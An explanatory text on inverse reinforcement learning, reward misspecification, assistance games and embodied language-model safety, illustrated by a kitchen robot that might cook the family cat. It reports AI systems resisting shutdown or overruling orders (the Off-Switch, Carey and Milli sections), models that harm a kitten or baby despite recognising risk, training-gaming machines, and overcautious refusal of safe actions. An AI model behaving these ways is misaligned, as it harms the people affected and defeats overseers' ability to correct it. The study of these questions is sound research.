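Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a strict standard. One version of it counts the learner as right only if its reward function ranks every possible policy in the same order as the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out what follows. A learner that assumes perfect planning can't tolerate any error in its model. A learner that uses the softmax rule can tolerate a wrong β and nothing else, because a wrong β only multiplies all the weights by the same number. (With limited data, β still matters.)

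That standard treats a slightly wrong ranking as no better than a completely wrong one. In a later paper, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between two reward functions, as follows:

1. For each reward function, find all the others that differ from it only in ways that never affect the value of one policy compared with another, such as the terms in $h$ that cancel out along the way. Replace it with the smallest of these.
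2. Scale both results to length 1, so that multiplying every reward by ten makes no difference.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between them.

A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that ranks all policies equally is at a distance of 0.5 from any that doesn't.

For a single choice of dinner, the first step subtracts the average value. With a weight of −2 on attachment, toast is worth 4 to the family, stew 6 and the cat −12. With a weight of −1, a robot calculates 4, 6 and −2, and its distance from the truth is 0.07. With a weight of −0.1, it calculates 4, 6 and 7, and its distance is 0.92, because it ranks the cat above both toast and stew. Skalse and Abate use this measure because a small distance guarantees that the learner won't lose much by following the wrong reward function,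 while a large distance means that in some cases it could.

Their most surprising result concerns the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step away counts today. If the learner's figure is even slightly wrong, nobody can guarantee that the distance will be less than 0.5.

The woman walking to the shop shows how this happens. As before, the walk is worth −1 to her, dinner 3 and staying in 0, and she always buys dinner once she gets there. Now suppose that her real discount factor is 0.90, but the robot assumes 0.91. Setting out is worth −1 + 0.90 × 3 = 1.7 to her, so with β set to 1, the robot observes log odds of 1.7. It then looks for rewards that give 1.7 under its own assumption, and finds many:

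| Inferred value of walk | Inferred value of dinner | Setting out, discounted at 0.91 | Setting out, discounted at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.03 | 3 | 1.70 | 1.67 |
| −456.03 | 503 | 1.70 | −3.33 |

Both rows fit her behaviour perfectly under the robot's assumption. But if the robot later plans for her using the right discount factor, it will send her to the shop under the first row and keep her at home under the second. The robot can move value from the walk to the dinner without changing its predictions, as long as it compensates for the delay. Since it compensates at the wrong rate, each unit it moves adds a small error, and there is no limit to how many units it can move.

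The example also shows why the result is less alarming than it sounds. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor reverses the woman's decision only if the robot infers that dinner is worth more than 170, and nothing in her choices suggests a value that high. If the robot assumed that all rewards were between -10 and 10, the same error could change the value of setting out by only about 0.1. Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as worst-case and say that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the negative results. They warn that this isn't straightforward, because the true reward function has to be among those that remain.

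The learner's beliefs about what actions lead to can cause the same problem. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a person on a slippery floor tries to step right, and is equally likely to land directly to the right or on either diagonal. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the person's behaviour can't show which one is correct. On a dry floor, where the step always lands directly to the right, its reward is 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. A robot that learned on a slippery floor it believed to be dry could pick the wrong function.

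Skalse and Abate also prove that very small changes in behaviour can lead to opposite conclusions. If a family barely cares about anything, its choices are close to coin tosses, and a tiny change can shift them from 51 per cent one way to 51 per cent the other. Ruling out very small reward functions doesn't solve this, because a reward function can be large while almost all of it cancels out. In practice, the result matters most where people are nearly indifferent, and a mistake there usually does them little harm. The family would almost never choose the cat over toast, and no slight change in behaviour would turn that into a preference for cat.

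### When the error stays in proportion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives conditions under which the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the model of the human. One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best. Many of the paper's results also require *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that the likelihood falls steeply enough, with no flat stretches, as the learner moves away from the best-fitting weights.

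In the family's choice between stew and toast, the error in the robot's estimate grows roughly in proportion to the error in its model. The robot estimated the weight on nutrition at 1 because the family picked stew on 88 per cent of evenings. If a habit missing from the robot's model had reduced this to 86 per cent, the estimate would have been 0.91, and at 84 per cent it would have been 0.83.

Estimates based on vet bills are sensitive to small modelling errors, because the likelihood is almost flat once the cat's value is well above the bill. Suppose the cat is worth 400 units of food to the family, but one bill in a hundred goes unpaid because somebody loses the letter. A robot that doesn't know about lost letters sees the family pay 99 per cent of its 40-unit bills and, under the softmax rule, estimates the cat's value at 40 + ln 99, or about 45. This estimate is almost nine tenths too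 low, although the robot's model of the family's behaviour is wrong by only one percentage point.

Skalse and Abate object to these conditions because, in most real cases, more than one reward function fits the data best. They also call strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and note that Hong and colleagues don't say whether to expect it in typical circumstances. Finally, they object to measuring the error by the straight-line distance between reward functions, which has little to do with whether the robot decides correctly. Weights of −0.3 and −0.5 on attachment are 0.2 apart, but the robot cooks the cat with the first and spares it with the second. Weights of −45 and −400 are 355 apart, but the robot cooks the same dinner with either.

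The two sets of results are compatible because they cover different cases. Small modelling errors should do limited damage when a robot has few features, known options and a record with varied comparisons. But they can have a large effect on any weights that the record barely constrains. The robot can tell which case it is in by checking how sharply the likelihood falls as each weight changes. Chan and colleagues' simulations of biased people showed that a more accurate model also helps.

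### Keeping every reward that fits

If a single best estimate can be badly wrong, a robot might do better to keep all the reward functions that remain plausible. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for behaviour from several people, none of whom needs to behave perfectly. Their method doesn't require a model of how people slip. It needs only a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each person $k$ falls short of the best they could have done, and it keeps a reward function $r$ if everyone stays within their limit:

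$$\text{best achievable value under } r \;-\; \text{value person } k \text{ achieved under } r \;\leq\; \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

In the kitchen example, we fix the weight on nutrition at 1 and assume that nobody in the family ever chooses a meal more than 2 units worse than the best one available. The mother eats toast when she could have had the cat, which is worth $4 + 10w_s$ more. This difference can be at most 2, so $w_s$ is at most −0.2. Her son roasts a pet hen when he could have had toast. The hen is worth $3 + 2w_s$ more than toast, which must be at least −2, so $w_s$ is at least −2.5. The robot can't rule out any weight between −2.5 and −0.2.

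This range contains the family's real weight of −2 and excludes the weights of any family that hates its cat. But it also contains weights above −0.4, which would favour cooking the cat. A stricter limit of zero would remove those weights by narrowing the range to between −1.5 and −0.4. It would also remove the real weight, because at −2 the son's roast hen was a mistake that left him 1 unit worse off.

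Kim and colleagues prove that, if the limits are correct, more data never enlarges the set of candidate reward functions or removes the ones the learner is looking for. If different people's behaviour rules out enough of the alternatives, the set can shrink to just the reward functions that rate the best behaviour highest, even if nobody behaves that way.

They tested this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals. In the harder version, each simulated person knew about only one portal and ignored the rest. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the learned reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one person's data and 0.043 with twenty people's. A standard method related to the softmax rule stayed at about 0.55 regardless of how many people's data it used. It tends to reward what people do often, and nineteen out of twenty people ignored any given portal.

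In a second test, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and got the others wrong. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on the demonstrators' answers and checked whether it scored a correct answer above one with at most one error. On average it did so 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the standard method. A model that gave every answer the same score would have achieved 50 per cent.

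A set of this kind still depends on normative assumptions. One is the limit on how badly people choose, but that alone doesn't rule out the possibility that a person wants nothing. Unless the learner fixes some weight in advance, the set always includes a reward function that values everything equally, since nobody can do badly by its standard. To avoid picking it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that best separates people's behaviour from a clearly worse baseline, such as acting at random. This adds the assumption that people do better than the baseline.

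The limits are the weakest point. The method guarantees nothing if they are too strict, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps nobody knows the right figures. They suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs on separate data. In a home, the only separate data may be more of the family's behaviour. The learner that inferred almost nothing of value in Shah and colleagues' experiment would have done well on that test.

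## Using what language models already know about people's values

Readers of Russell's story know that the robot shouldn't cook the cat, although they have never met the family or seen a record of its dinners. They know how people generally feel about their pets. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, seem to have this knowledge too. A robot that started with it would have far less to learn from the family's choices.

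### Would a machine that can cook dinner cook the cat?

Some critics doubted Russell's scenarios because they thought a truly intelligent machine would know better. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed *Human Compatible* for Nature in October 2019 and saw nothing intelligent in the book's hypothetical robot that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. Later that month, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in the New York Times that an intelligent robot's behaviour would be "tempered by the common sense, values and social judgment" that general intelligence requires. On this view, a robot that understands recipes, hunger and children would also understand how people feel about their pets.

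Mitchell gave a fuller argument in 2022, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She rejected the idea that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. In people, she wrote, intelligence is closely connected to goals, values and culture, so an intelligent machine's goals would probably have to develop through its own upbringing. She also doubted that inverse reinforcement learning could teach values. Researchers had used it to teach robots backflips, but a value like truthfulness is much harder to define, since people also want an assistant to withhold some information to protect someone's privacy or avoid insulting them.

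Her evidence comes from human psychology, and every human grew up in some society, so it doesn't show that a machine built differently would need human values to be competent. The objection is also weaker if "general intelligence" includes good social judgement by definition, because a company could still sell a robot that cooks the cat, even though the robot would lack general intelligence in that sense.

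Mitchell wrote in the same essay that getting machines to grasp humanlike concepts was still the most important open problem in AI. Language models have since made a great deal of progress on it, and a current model can easily explain why a family wouldn't want to eat its cat. So the critics were partly right, because machines did pick up common sense about pets as they became more capable. This doesn't show that a robot would use that common sense when it acts.

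### What a language model adds to the estimate

This knowledge enters Bayes' rule as the *prior*, which is how plausible each set of weights was before the robot saw any choices. The record of stew and toast fits every weight on attachment equally well, so the robot's final belief about that weight is the same as its prior. A language model can supply a better prior than an arbitrary default of zero.

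For example, the robot could ask a language model how often a family with a cat like this one would choose to eat it rather than toast. If the answer is one time in 10,000, the log odds are about −9.2, and with $w_n$ at 1 the robot solves $4 + 10w_s = -9.2$ to get a weight on attachment of about −1.3. An answer of one in a million would give −1.8. The family's real weight of −2 corresponds to about one in nine million, so both answers are far too high, but the robot spares the cat with either.

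Other decisions need a more precise weight. At a weight of −1.3 the cat is worth 13 units of food to the family, and at −2 it is worth 20. A robot deciding whether to approve a vet's bill of 16 units would refuse at −1.3 but approve at −2.

Text is useful because people write about things they rarely do. Few have had to choose between a pet and a meal, but many have described grieving for an animal or giving something up to care for one. People also write about their mistakes, so a language model can learn many shared normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies because writing is also behaviour, so the robot has to assume that people mostly mean what they write. The robot should also expect text to be somewhat biased towards what people think they ought to value. A weight on health inferred from text would probably match the plans people made in Amsterdam better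 than the snacks they took.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of language models as judges of household harms. Two models rated the severity of 41 hazards, such as wiping a hot stove burner, from 1 to 10. Their rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94, but models that learned from similar text might well agree anyway. Better evidence comes from three people who compared 30 pairs of hazards. Their majority verdict matched the models' order in 28 pairs. The two hazards in each pair always came from different severity levels, so the test left out many of the closest calls. It also covered only the order of the hazards, and the robot needs a ratio to decide how large a bill the cat is worth.

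### Does knowing people's values solve the problem?

If a language model can already identify which outcomes people would like, a large part of the problem might seem solved. Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) made a careful version of this case against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

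MIRI's writers had used stories much like Russell's. In one, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In another, from the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Barnett took such stories to be partly about *value identification*, the problem of specifying a function that scores outcomes as people would. He argued that GPT-4 came close to providing such a function, because anybody could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. He concluded that MIRI should now consider alignment somewhat easier than it had previously thought. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand them.

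Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting human values into the machine's preferences, and that the complexity of those values mattered because it made this harder. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. His colleague Nate Soares, whom Barnett quotes, had likewise written that most of the problem was "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all."

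In the kitchen, Yudkowsky's worry is that the robot will know the right weight but not act on it. The obvious fix is to have the robot maximise its language model's score for how good a dinner is. One critic objected that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, which nobody would call a solution. Others replied that a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the situation, whereas a language model could follow every step of a plan. That is an advantage, but a robot that searches thousands of dinners for the highest score will tend to find any that the model has scored too high by mistake, so the scores have to be more accurate the more plans it searches.

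The two sides also disagree about training. MIRI's defenders argue that a false belief leads to errors that training can correct, while a machine with the wrong preferences may make no errors at all. Their opponents point out that developers can penalise bad behaviour as well as wrong answers. The defenders respond that a machine with some other aim might behave well because it expected good behaviour to serve that aim. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem then applies to the machine as it did to the family, because good behaviour in training fits more than one reward function. GPT-4's behaviour therefore can't establish either that it shares people's preferences or that it merely predicts them.

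A year later, Barnett thought he had worded the post carelessly, and he restated his main point as a claim about what models do. He wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, without the rigid literalism of the old stories. Yudkowsky and Soares remained unconvinced. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say an AI could act nice 95 per cent of the time today for reasons that don't lead to a good future. They add that a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever, although they don't expect an AI's values to come that close to ours. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published a response to the book.

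Nobody can yet test what a superintelligence would prefer. Barnett's restated claim is easier to check, at least for the models that might soon control household robots.

### Knowing about the hazard and hitting the cat

In *Look Before You Jump In* (November 2026), Chang, Yang and colleagues put twelve language models that can read images in charge of a simulated robot arm. The models included flagships from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They received images of a kitchen table from two cameras and gave commands such as "pick", "place" and "refuse". Their general instructions included nothing about safety, but described the home and everything in the images as real.

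The researchers built 91 hazardous scenes from safety standards and insurance surveys. The hazards included fire, poisoning, electric shock and property damage. In 34 scenes the request sounded ordinary and only the picture showed the danger, as when the robot was asked to close a microwave with a cat in the way of the door. In 27 others the danger was clear from the words alone, as in a request to put a knife on top of a baby. None of these tasks could be completed safely, so the right response was always to refuse. Twelve further scenes involved similar actions with nothing at risk, to test whether a model could do the work at all.

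Each model faced the hazardous scenes in two ways. In one it controlled the arm, and a program checked the state of the simulation for harm after every step. In the other it saw the same picture and instruction and only had to say whether carrying the instruction out would be risky. The results for six of the twelve show how far apart the two could be:

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm | Completed the safe tasks |
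|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% | 8% | 70% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93% | 3% | 3% | 8% |

Ten of the twelve models called more than 87 per cent of the instructions risky, but only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70 per cent of episodes. Overall, the models refused in 27.3 per cent of episodes and caused harm in 37.4 per cent. In the rest they failed for some other reason, usually because they couldn't do the task. Qwen3-VL-235B's low rate of harm reflects this lack of ability, since it could hardly do the safe tasks either.

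When asked, GPT-6 Astra described closing the microwave near the cat as risky. When it controlled the arm, its plan was to keep clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the cat.

The gap between how models answer questions about risk and how they act may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Chang and colleagues asked the risk question only about hazardous scenes, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100 per cent. The question itself may also make a model pay more attention to danger, just as Hare and colleagues' participants gave more weight to health when told to consider it. A kitchen robot would not be asked about danger unless its designers built in that question.

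To find out why the models caused harm, the researchers looked at the short explanations the models wrote after choosing their actions. In 48.7 per cent of harmful episodes, the model neither mentioned the victim nor described the source of the danger as a hazard. In 26.2 per cent, it mentioned the victim or the source of the danger but showed no sign of recognising a danger, for instance by using a baby as a landmark for placing an object. In 16.3 per cent, it identified a danger and went ahead anyway, often while guarding against the wrong thing. One model put medicine next to a baby while taking care to keep the arm away from the child. In the remaining 8.7 per cent, it misread the scene. The first figure may overstate how often the models overlooked the hazard, because a model could have registered the hazard without writing it down.

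The models harmed a kitten in 37.5 per cent of the episodes in which one was at risk, but they mentioned the kitten or the hazard in all but 16.9 per cent of those harmful episodes. They mentioned danger to property much less often. They refused only 18.9 per cent of tasks that would break or overheat something, and when they did the damage, they had failed to mention the danger 82.2 per cent of the time. This suggests that heirlooms would be at risk, since they look like any other property to a robot that doesn't know their history.

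When the general instructions added that people, babies and animals in the images were living beings and not dolls or toys, refusals rose from 27.3 to 36.6 per cent and harm fell by about a fifth, from 37.4 to 30.4 per cent. This reminder may have worked by drawing attention to possible victims, as Chang and colleagues suggest, or by correcting models that had misidentified the baby as a doll. Having the models write out their reasoning before acting made almost no difference.

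These results count against Barnett's restated claim, at least for robots. Closing a microwave on a cat because someone said "close the microwave" is much like flooding a room because someone said to fill the cauldron. The results also give little support to Yudkowsky's argument, because he worries about a machine that understands the harm and doesn't care, whereas many of these models seem not to have considered the harm at all. A learner that fitted weights to GPT-6 Luna's behaviour would conclude that the model hardly minds hurting people and pets, and could be making the same mistake as the robot that watched a half-asleep father pick up his mother's cup.

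Chang and colleagues also tested eight systems that turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. Developers had built these systems by training language models on demonstrations that contained no refusals, and the systems almost never declined a task. When Chang and colleagues trained one of them further on harmless demonstrations, it completed twice as many of the safe tasks, but its rate of harm rose from 19 to 35 per cent. Evidently, a robot built from a language model won't necessarily use what the language model had learned.

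These scenes test whether a robot notices a hazard and acts on it, but none requires it to weigh a family's attachment to a pet against the need for food. Hitting a cat with a microwave door is wrong whether or not anyone is fond of the cat, and refusing only leaves the door open. A model could refuse all 91 tasks and still be unable to estimate how much the family would pay a vet to treat the cat.

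### Safe plans for longer tasks

A similar gap appears when models work from written descriptions, so misreading images can't be the whole explanation. For their *CAPSafe* benchmark, which appeared in October 2026, Farag and colleagues first asked nine models whether single actions were safe, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples. They then had the models plan 243 household tasks, such as microwaving a potato, in homes that each contained about 12 potential hazards among nearly 100 objects. Unlike the microwave with the cat in front of it, every task had at least one safe solution, such as taking a metal spoon out of the microwave first.

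Gemini 3 Pro correctly labelled 99.2 per cent of the unsafe single actions, but it also labelled nearly 23 per cent of the safe ones unsafe. Given only ordinary examples of good plans, it completed 93 per cent of the longer tasks, but only 36 per cent safely. With examples of safe planning, written safety guidelines and a chance to revise its plan, it completed 78 per cent safely, while no other model exceeded 64 per cent. Qwen3-32B classified single actions most accurately, at 92.6 per cent, but even with help only about half its plans avoided every hazard.

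The standard was strict, since a single hazard, such as a cupboard left open, made the whole plan unsafe. The guidelines may have improved Gemini's results partly by showing it what the test counted as a hazard. The models were also older than the best ones in Chang and colleagues' study. Still, written guidelines did little for the smaller open models, while worked examples of safe plans improved all nine. A robot's designers may therefore get more from showing a model how to use what it knows than from repeating the rules.

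### What the model can't know about one family's cup

A robot that always acted on its language model's knowledge would still make mistakes about particular objects. Text can show that people are usually attached to their pets and how much they generally mind losing things they are attached to, but not how attached this father is to this cup.

Suppose the robot is clearing a shelf and finds an old chipped cup. The space is worth 1 unit to the family, and the weight on attachment is −2. Most chipped cups have an attachment of about 0.1, so throwing one out loses 0.2 units. One in 200 is an heirloom with an attachment of 10, and throwing that out loses 20. The average loss is about 0.3, which is less than the space is worth, so a robot with perfectly accurate general knowledge throws the cup away. That is the right choice in 199 of 200 homes, but it does serious damage in the father's home,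 where the cup is an heirloom.

General knowledge can also make a robot overestimate attachment. A farmer may keep a cat only to catch mice, and a robot that assumed the usual affection would run up vet's bills the farmer never wanted. Groups of households may also differ from those best represented in a model's training data. Farag and colleagues acknowledge that their test homes mainly reflect European and North American customs. To correct for such differences, the robot needs evidence from the household itself, and in the case of the cup, it needs that evidence before it clears the shelf.

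## Asking and acting while the weights are uncertain

The obvious way to get evidence from a household is to ask. According to Northeastern University, Russell wants a robot that notices the empty fridge and the cat, then calls the mother to check whether cat is an acceptable dinner. A robot that tracks its uncertainty can do this without a special rule about phone calls, by weighing the inconvenience of a call against the harm of a mistake.

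### When a phone call is worth making

Suppose the robot has narrowed the weight on attachment to either 0, meaning the family is indifferent to the cat, or −10, meaning the family is attached to it. As before, the cat has 4 more units of nutrition than toast and an attachment of 10. Cooking the cat instead of serving toast therefore gains 4 if the family is indifferent and loses 96 if it is attached. Phoning the mother loses 1, because it interrupts her and delays dinner. For now, assume she always gives the right answer.

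Let $p$ be the probability that the family is indifferent. Compared with toast, the expected values are:

$$\text{cook} = 4p - 96(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{ask} = 4p - 1$$

Asking never risks the loss of 96, because the robot then cooks the cat only if the mother agrees.

| Probability of indifference | Toast | Ask | Cook | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 | −86 | Toast |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −46 | Ask |
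| 0.9 | 0 | 2.6 | −6 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 0 | 2.9 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.999 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | Cook |

The robot should serve toast if $p$ is below 0.25, ask if it is between 0.25 and about 0.99, and cook the cat without asking only if it is higher. The range for asking is wide because a call is a minor interruption compared with losing a cat the family loves. Below 0.25 the mother would probably say no, and the small chance of a slightly better dinner doesn't justify calling her.

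The row for 0.97 shows why the robot should keep the whole distribution. If it kept only the most probable weight, 0, it would cook the cat. If it kept the average weight, −0.3, cooking would still be 1 ahead of toast. In both cases it would skip a call that is worth making, because a single number doesn't show how much an answer could change the robot's estimate.

False confidence has the same effect. Suppose the robot starts with $p$ at 0.5 and sees the family shoo the cat off the table, which it thinks an indifferent family is three times as likely to do. After four such evenings the odds of indifference are 81 to 1, and the robot would still phone. After the fifth they are 243 to 1, $p$ is 0.996, and it cooks the cat. Its only mistake is to treat the evenings as independent evidence. The family may just have a rule about cats on tables, in which case five evenings are hardly more informative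 than one, and $p$ should be about 0.75, where asking is worth 2 and cooking is worth −21.

A robot with no feature for attachment is in an even worse position. It calculates that cooking the cat is certain to gain 4, so no answer could justify the call.

### Assistance games

An *assistance game* extends this reasoning from one phone call to everything a person and a robot do together. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game with two players, a person and a robot, that goes as follows:

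1. Chance picks the starting situation and the person's weights. The person sees the weights but the robot doesn't, although both know how likely each set of weights was.
2. Both players see the current situation, and each chooses an action.
3. Both score the same reward, which depends on the person's weights, and each sees what the other did.
4. The situation changes, and they choose again.

The robot has a reason to learn because it can't score well without knowing the weights. The person has a reason to teach it, which can change how they behave. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51, and she considers only her own turn, she will make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot will then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes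 one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as if nobody were watching. A father who knows the robot is learning from him might make a show of washing his mother's cup by hand, and a robot that took this for his normal behaviour would overestimate his attachment.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can play optimally by considering only the current situation and its present belief about the weights. Once it can learn nothing more, it should act on the average weights. So if $p$ is 0.97 and nobody answers the phone, the robot should cook the cat, at least if it trusts that figure and can't wait for the mother to call back.

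The game has only one person in it, but real robots affect many. In his talk, Russell imagined one robot that delays plane flights to suit its owner's dinner plans and another that abandons the family to help poor people in Sudan. Sharing one person's reward function doesn't settle how much a robot should do for everybody else.

### Why an uncertain robot lets people stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a robot that a person may want to switch off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational person allows the plan only if it is good for them.

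In the kitchen, with toast for dinner if the mother switches the robot off, waiting is worth $4p$. Its advantage over the robot's next best choice is:

$$\Delta = \min\{\,4p,\; 96(1-p)\,\}$$

This is the value of the phone call before subtracting its drawbacks. It is never negative if the mother decides rationally, but it shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the family is indifferent, from 2.9 at a probability of 0.97 to about 0.1 at 0.999 and zero at 1. The argument also depends on the mother's decision carrying information. If the robot thought she pressed the switch at random, it would have no reason to wait for her.

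Because people make mistakes, a very confident robot may do better to act without asking them. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. If the mother follows the softmax rule with β at 1, she will turn down a harmless dinner worth 4 about 2 per cent of the time. Once $p$ passes roughly 0.9993, those refusals lose more expected value than the remaining risk to the cat, and the robot goes ahead even if waiting itself loses nothing. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

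### When the robot is confidently wrong

A robot that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring if a mistake makes it wrongly certain. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a mistake can also stop it deferring while it is still uncertain about the person's weights. In the paper's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot score the bad outcome as 54. The robot still doesn't know which outcome it will get, but it prefers both to the safe action, so it ignores the person's advice and any order to shut down. The resulting losses average 2.5 per game, more than the person can gain from all the other cases.

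A kitchen robot with the same bug would calculate a gain of either 4 or 104 from cooking the cat. It would be uncertain about the weight on attachment, as its designers intended, but would have no reason to phone because it would expect a gain either way.

In an earlier 2017 paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were more optimistic about this problem. They prove that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with a correct model can do better by working out what they want than by always obeying. But in their simulations, a robot whose model is missing features obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that always obeys. A robot whose model has extra, irrelevant features obeys more than it needs to, but still does better than one that always obeys.

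The kitchen example shows why missing features are so harmful. Nutrition is 4 for toast, 6 for stew and 8 for the cat. If nutrition is the robot's only feature, a positive weight makes the cat the best dinner and a negative weight makes toast the best, but no value of the weight ranks stew above both. When the mother orders stew, the robot can only conclude that she has made a mistake, and it overrules her. If the robot also has a feature for attachment, a negative weight on attachment can explain her order, and the robot makes stew.

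Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features instead of too few. They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, and checks what share of those orders its model would have led it to follow if each had been its first. If that share is well below 100 per cent, the model probably lacks something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

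Carey replies that a safeguard against some errors still lets the robot ignore people when it has other errors. He argues that an off switch is for cases where everything else has failed, so it should work even if the robot's beliefs are wrong. He would prefer one small, carefully checked part of the program to obey shutdown orders whatever the robot believes. In his example, this makes the person's average result positive again, at 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach the gamble by a route where the switch doesn't work, it takes that route. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as being over whether treating a shutdown order as evidence is a feature or a bug in these robots.

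The two sides largely agree about the mechanism, and a fixed rule seems to do little harm in the kitchen. Suppose the robot must always phone before killing an animal. The rule leaves it about 0.9 worse off when it is rightly 99.9 per cent sure, but 47 better off when it is equally sure and $p$ should have been 0.5. The rule is therefore better on average if $p$ should have been 0.5 in more than about one in 50 of the robot's confident judgements. The earlier results on wrong models of human choice give little reason to expect fewer errors than that.

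### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the calculation much faster and dropped the requirement that the person be rational, but the games remained small. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used a much larger game, in which a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft with help from an assistant that can't see the plan. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. The score rises by 1 when either player correctly places or removes a block, and falls by 1 when either does so incorrectly.

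A standard training method, PPO, failed at this. The assistant didn't know the plan and got most blocks wrong at first, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero uses separate parts of a neural network to predict the house from what the person has done so far and to predict the person's next action. The assistant then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does. With the same simulated person, it built 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for the best version of PPO.

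The researchers also needed a model of human choice to train the assistant with, so they recorded five people building houses and compared eight models. The two that simply maximised reward, one with softmax-style noise, predicted people's actions badly. These models finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 per cent. Assistants trained with these two models were also the least helpful. The best results came from models that imitated the recorded people and added some planning.

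With one of those better models as the simulated person, the assistants compared as follows:

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | n/a |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with each kind of help. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. If it had built the walls too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

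The assistant also did more when it knew more about the person's plan. It could dig out a foundation as soon as the person had marked the outline, but it needed specific knowledge of the plan for the final decorations. The theory predicts this behaviour, and the assistant showed it in a game far too large to solve exactly.

Mistakes in Minecraft are minor, though. A wrong block carries a penalty of 1 and the assistant can remove it, so guessing and waiting for a correction is often a good strategy. Correcting a robot after it has cooked the cat doesn't undo the harm. The participants also had a definite plan in front of them, so the assistant never had to infer a goal that people were themselves conflicted about.

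### Do language models ask when they should?

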